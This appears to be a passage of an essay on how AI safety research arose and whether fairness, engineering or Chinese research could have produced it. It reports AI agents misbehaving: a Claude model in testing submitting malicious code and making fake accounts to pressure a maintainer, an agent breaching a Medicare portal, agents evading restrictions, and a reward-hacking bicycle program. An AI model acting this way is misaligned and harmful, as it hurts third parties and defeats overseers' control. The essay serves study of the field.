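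The same month, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In its October report, the institute said that no harm had resulted.

A software engineer who had never heard of Bostrom or Yudkowsky would want to know why these systems behaved as they did and how to prevent it. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a field starting in 2026 would have had failures to study, and companies and governments willing to pay for the work. If AI had advanced more slowly without the early community, similar incidents would probably have happened a few years later.

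Such a field would have learned less from these failures at first. Hugging Face could still have discovered the break-in, but METR worked out what the agents were trying to do because its staff already specialised in testing AI systems. Some failures might also have stayed secret for longer. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and Information Age reported that nobody told the Australian government until September.

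## Similar research that began outside the founding community

Engineers who had never heard of Yudkowsky or Bostrom would probably have investigated the agent incidents of 2026. Older evidence of what outsiders would study comes from the 2010s, when several groups with their own donors and values were already researching harm from AI. Computer scientists and lawyers studied algorithms that discriminate, engineers studied unreliable machine learning, and Chinese scientists wrote about machines that might surpass people. If any of these groups came to study loss of control on its own, it could have taken the founding community's place.

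### Fairness in machine learning

American researchers began trying to define fairness mathematically soon after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. They studied bias in standardised tests and in hiring, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), and discovered that reasonable definitions could conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants from one group would do a job well, but only 30 of 100 from another. An employer who hires those 90 people treats equally able individuals alike, but hires from the first group at twice the rate. To hire equal shares, the employer would have to reject some applicants who would do the job well or hire some who would not. Researchers in the 1970s developed many of the modern ideas about fairness but never agreed on a definition.

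Computer scientists returned to the question once companies and officials began using machine learning to make decisions about people. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a report on an expert workshop, describes a small number of papers dating back to at least 2008. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil recalled in a post on her blog mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), that when she left her job in 2011 to study the subject, she knew of nobody else thinking about it. Since there were already papers on it, her impression suggests that the researchers were scattered.

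In December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas brought researchers together for a one-day workshop at a large machine learning conference in Montreal. Their announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cited growing anxiety about automated decisions in employment, healthcare, education and policing. They were also responding to a White House report from that year that warned such decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it.

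The group held its own conference, now called ACM FAccT, at New York University in February 2018 and expected more than 450 people, according to the conference's account. Fairness research had therefore gone from a few papers a year to a peer-reviewed conference in about a decade. By contrast, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, a quarter of a century after the field's first institute opened.

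Large donations came after the first workshops. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund opened in January 2017 with $27 million. According to GeekWire, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network gave $10 million each, and the Knight Foundation gave $5 million. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists a grant for a research conference on fairness among the fund's first grants. The Montreal workshop had taken place more than two years earlier. Fairness researchers could begin their work while employed in existing computer science or law posts, whereas Yudkowsky needed donors to pay him from the beginning.

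Google and Facebook's research arm also helped to pay for the first conference. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) complains that technology companies employ many of the conference's organisers. One of its examples of corporate influence is an audit of hiring software that the conference published in 2021. The software's maker funded the audit, supplied four of its eight authors and set the criteria that the outside researchers agreed to examine. AI safety is evidently not the only field that depends on a few rich funders, although companies that sell AI have different interests from donors who worry about its dangers.

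| | Fairness research | AI safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that worried the founders | Discrimination by systems already in use | Loss of control of systems nobody had built |
| First organisers | Researchers with a place in existing disciplines | A self-taught theorist and two donors, then a philosopher |
| Official interest at the start | Civil rights law and a White House report | Almost none |
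| First large donations | Came after the research had begun | Paid for the first full-time work |
| Main early meeting places | Academic workshops | Mailing lists, web forums and small institutes |

AI safety and fairness research both had machine learning systems to study, outside funding and committed organisers by the time they grew quickly. Fairness research grew without longtermism, the rationalist community or a fear of extinction, so none of these is necessary for research on harm from AI in general. It also owed little to any progress in AI that the founding community may have caused, because even simple statistical models can discriminate.

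Fairness researchers had advantages that people worried about superintelligence lacked in 2000. The law already defined the harm, people had suffered it, and the government wanted technical help. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, think that AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. A field that grows this way is unlikely to study a harm that has not happened yet.

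Some of its members also object to doing so on principle, an objection Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". On this view, attention to unlikely catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people AI already harms, many of them from marginalised groups. Even if the argument is correct, people who accept it would have been poor substitutes for AI safety's founders.

### Engineering problems with their own origins

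Several topics that AI safety researchers now study began as ordinary technical problems. Computer scientists took an early interest in deliberate attacks on machine learning partly because spammers reworded their messages to get past filters. In 2013 researchers found that changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it, and they called such altered inputs adversarial examples. This research would exist without Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and it would probably have led to research on how people can trick chatbots into giving dangerous instructions.

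In all these cases, however, a person attacks the model. Security researchers would have had little reason to treat the model itself as a possible attacker until AI agents began breaking into computers. They would then have had useful methods ready, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Building safety together* traces red-teaming to cybersecurity and to interdisciplinary research on responsible AI.

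Safe exploration began with machines that learn by trial and error, since a robot that tries everything may break itself or hurt someone. A common approach is to give the machine a second score, a cost, and to look for behaviour that maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost below a limit:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

If each fall has a cost of one and the limit d is 0.01, the robot is allowed to fall once in a hundred attempts on average. The designer has to decide beforehand what counts as a cost. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found a large group of papers on such problems, with close links to control engineering. Most researchers working on them could have spent their whole careers finding better ways to respect a given limit without asking whether a very capable machine would find harmful behaviour that the limit did not cover.

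Research on badly chosen rewards comes much closer to that question. In 1998 two researchers in Copenhagen trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. If the program earns a point for each metre it gains, a circle that takes it ten metres closer and then ten metres back earns ten points every lap. Deducting a point for each metre it retreats would reduce that total to zero.

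A year later, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this solution. In the simplest case, the designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), and the program receives a bonus of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. The bonuses around any loop add up to zero, so the program cannot gain by going in circles, and its best behaviour is the same as without the bonuses.

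Russell later became a leading advocate of research on losing control of AI, while Ng dismissed the fear of killer robots. They had solved a problem with faulty rewards together, so that technical experience was not enough to make someone worry about superintelligence. Russell was also interested in the loss of control before the proof, and he had read Omohundro and Bostrom before he campaigned on the issue.

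Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also observe that early work on training safer agents mostly addressed technical difficulties, while later studies explicitly tried to match machines' rewards to human goals. One would expect this change whether the engineers were slowly approaching the founders' problem by themselves or had read the founders' work, so the review cannot be used to tell which happened.

Fairness researchers and regulators both wanted interpretable systems. Hardt and Barocas's workshop covered how to build accurate classifiers that were easy to interpret, and the 2017 ethics fund supported work on interpretability because new European data protection rules were about to take effect. A bank that refuses someone a loan may need to know which facts led to the decision, while a researcher who fears deception needs to know whether the reasons a model gives are its real ones. The same tools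 may help with both, but the bank's problem would not lead it to study deception.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a chip or program meets a written specification. It can't be used to prove that people will keep control of a system until someone specifies precisely what keeping control means. Horvitz's AAAI panel wanted more research on verification, though most of its members doubted there would be a large-scale loss of control. This suggests that verification researchers would have worked only on reliability, at least while AI systems were weak.

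System safety engineers study how whole organisations and machines fail in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) argues that AI developers should adopt these engineers' practices of building in redundancy, monitoring systems continuously and revising rules as evidence accumulates. She responds to the objection that present-day methods may not work on superintelligence with the example of aircraft inspections, which became stringent through decades of learning from failures.

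That process works only if people survive each failure with enough control to correct the design. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) describes conventional safety science as trying to keep risks acceptable while a technology operates under standard conditions. Conventional methods suit a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than a system that defeats attempts to correct it. Still, small incidents can warn of larger ones. Safety engineers would probably have begun to study loss of control after AI agents had evaded restrictions a few times, as agents did in 2026, but it is hard to see what would have prompted them to start twenty years earlier.

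### China

China has its own universities, language and government, but safety research there is an independent test only if the idea did not spread from the founding community. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it about comparisons between cultures.

Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote in 2015 about a "superbrain" that might match or surpass the human brain. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang hoped it would be less narrow-minded than humanity, but admitted that people might meet either angels or devils. He ended the article by quoting Turing. It appeared a year after *Superintelligence*, but Huang based his forecast mainly on the possibility of imitating the brain, so he may have reached the subject independently.

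In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the risks of artificial general intelligence, which they attributed to uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Logogram notes that this list roughly matches an earlier Western division of the problem, but finds parts of the paper confused. At one point Huang and his co-authors recommend evolving human values inside a computer, then call this extremely difficult and suggest copying a whole brain instead. They may have arrived at their list independently, but they could also have read Western work, which had been easy to find for years.

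*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents to trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. According to the paper, the subject gained legitimacy when prominent Chinese scientists and officials took part in the Bletchley summit and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The paper presents China as a case of ideas spreading from abroad into a different political system.

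Some of the people who spread AI safety ideas in China had direct ties to the founding community. Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing company Concordia AI, is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to GovAI's page *Brian Tse*. The centre began as a team at Bostrom's institute. Concordia translated Western writing on alignment and organised a lecture series in China whose speakers included Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark. One forum user guessed in the post *AI Safety in China* that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in the field, most of them expatriates and effective altruists. The guess probably left out Chinese academics who did related work under other names.

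Chinese research has since grown considerably. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced models and identified 11 main research groups. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the most active groups, worked with Concordia on a risk-management framework that draws on foreign practice (AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*). In July 2026 Concordia launched a new version of its risk-monitoring platform, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

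Chinese researchers look most independent in their funding. State-backed laboratories and universities employ Huang and Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai laboratory, so once the ideas had arrived, China could pay people to work on them itself. The government's reasons were partly diplomatic. In February 2025 several institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions, so even this association is largely a response to foreign ones.

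Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped establish Chinese AI research in 1978, is a better example of a separate origin. He worried that deep learning was unreliable, hard to explain and hard to control. In a 2022 speech he said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", and recalled that people had expected to lose control of robots only when machines became about as intelligent as humans. Zhang was mainly concerned with biased algorithms and fake videos, and his concerns are close to those of Western reliability engineers. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards.

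Chinese officials have been slow to go further. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, but gave the risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Without foreign influence, China would probably still have produced research on reliable AI, and perhaps a few essays like Huang's, but there is little sign that it would have developed an organised field before the West did.

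### How the choice of papers affects the measurements

Two studies from 2025 try to measure these divisions. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly co-author papers within their own group, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that most peer-reviewed safety papers have no explicit connection to existential risk. Neither study was designed to test whether most safety research developed without the founding community.

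Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords taken from surveys of each field. The safety list includes "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "interpretability", "formal verification" and "testing". In a trial, the keywords had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. A language model then removed nearly half of the papers the keywords had found. The resulting collection is broad and includes both researchers who built on Yudkowsky's ideas and engineers who may never have read him.

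About a fifth of the papers in the study's final set came from two conferences devoted to AI ethics. Safety researchers have no equivalent conferences, and the study left out preprints, which they use heavily. It therefore covers the centre of the ethics community better than the centre of the safety community.

Some of the distances in the study are also smaller than the word "schism" suggests. If coauthors count as one step apart, five steps are enough to connect 23.6% of pairs of safety specialists, 16.9% of pairs with one specialist from each field, and only 15.0% of pairs of ethics specialists. If the labels were random, about 21.5% of the mixed pairs would be within five steps, so the gap between the fields is real, but ethics specialists are as far from one another as from safety specialists. The evidence on who writes papers together is stronger. Even so, the data begin in 2020, when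 both fields already existed, and people can take ideas from authors they never work with, as many Chinese scientists did.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 candidate papers. They added 117 by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after excluding, among others, papers that did not clearly give the need for safe AI as their motive. Kasirzadeh reports that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies.

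A paper's subject is a poor guide to where its ideas came from, since a paper that never mentions extinction can still draw on work by people who feared it. One of the review's leading examples of practical work is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, a method that Christiano and others had developed partly because they worried about misaligned AI. The search also has the opposite problem, because it includes engineers who may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers.

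In their 2026 study, the same two researchers kept the original 383 safety papers and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Anthropic. These additions made up nearly four-fifths of the safety papers. This time the researchers described AI safety as mainly an effort to anticipate risks from more capable systems, and AI ethics as long concerned with injustice and harm that has already occurred. Collecting papers from safety organisations captures much more of those organisations' concerns than searching for engineering terms, which finds mostly engineering research.

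A better test of independence would be whether researchers were already working on a safety problem, such as why agents exploit their rewards, before they read anything from the founding community. Work by someone who switched to the subject after reading *Superintelligence* or "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would not count as a separate origin, even if that person had never taken the community's money.

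### How much of today's field these routes could have produced

Other researchers could probably have written most of the papers that now count as AI safety under a broad definition, though some at a different time.

| Research | Who might have done it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data, deliberate attacks and safe exploration | Machine learning, security and control engineers | About when it actually began |
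| Explaining decisions and auditing for bias | Fairness researchers, helped by regulation | About when it actually began |
| Faulty rewards and learning from human feedback | Reinforcement learning researchers and AI companies | Perhaps a few years later |
| Agents that evade restrictions | Security and system safety engineers | After the first serious incidents |
| Machines that might resist shutdown or hide their aims, studied before any had done so | No obvious group | Unclear |

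These dates are rough judgements, and the third row is the least certain, because nobody knows how long a purely commercial effort would have taken.

Governments would also have had a different idea of AI safety. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights with a Californian bill from 2024. The Blueprint called for safe and effective systems, which meant independent audits, limits on data use and protection from harm such as discrimination. The bill, which the governor vetoed, mainly addressed mass casualties and very large financial losses. Without the founding community, officials alarmed by ChatGPT in 2023 might still have opened institutes to test AI, but they would probably have hired more experts on discrimination and cybersecurity, and fewer people who had spent years thinking about whether a model might deceive its testers.

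The questions with no obvious source outside the founding community are those that make sense only if one takes future systems seriously before they exist. They include how to correct a machine that has a reason to resist correction, how to judge work that no person can check, and how to use a model safely if it may be working against its users. Outside researchers have been slow to take up the last question, even after others had set it out, and the leading machine learning conferences have accepted very few papers on it.
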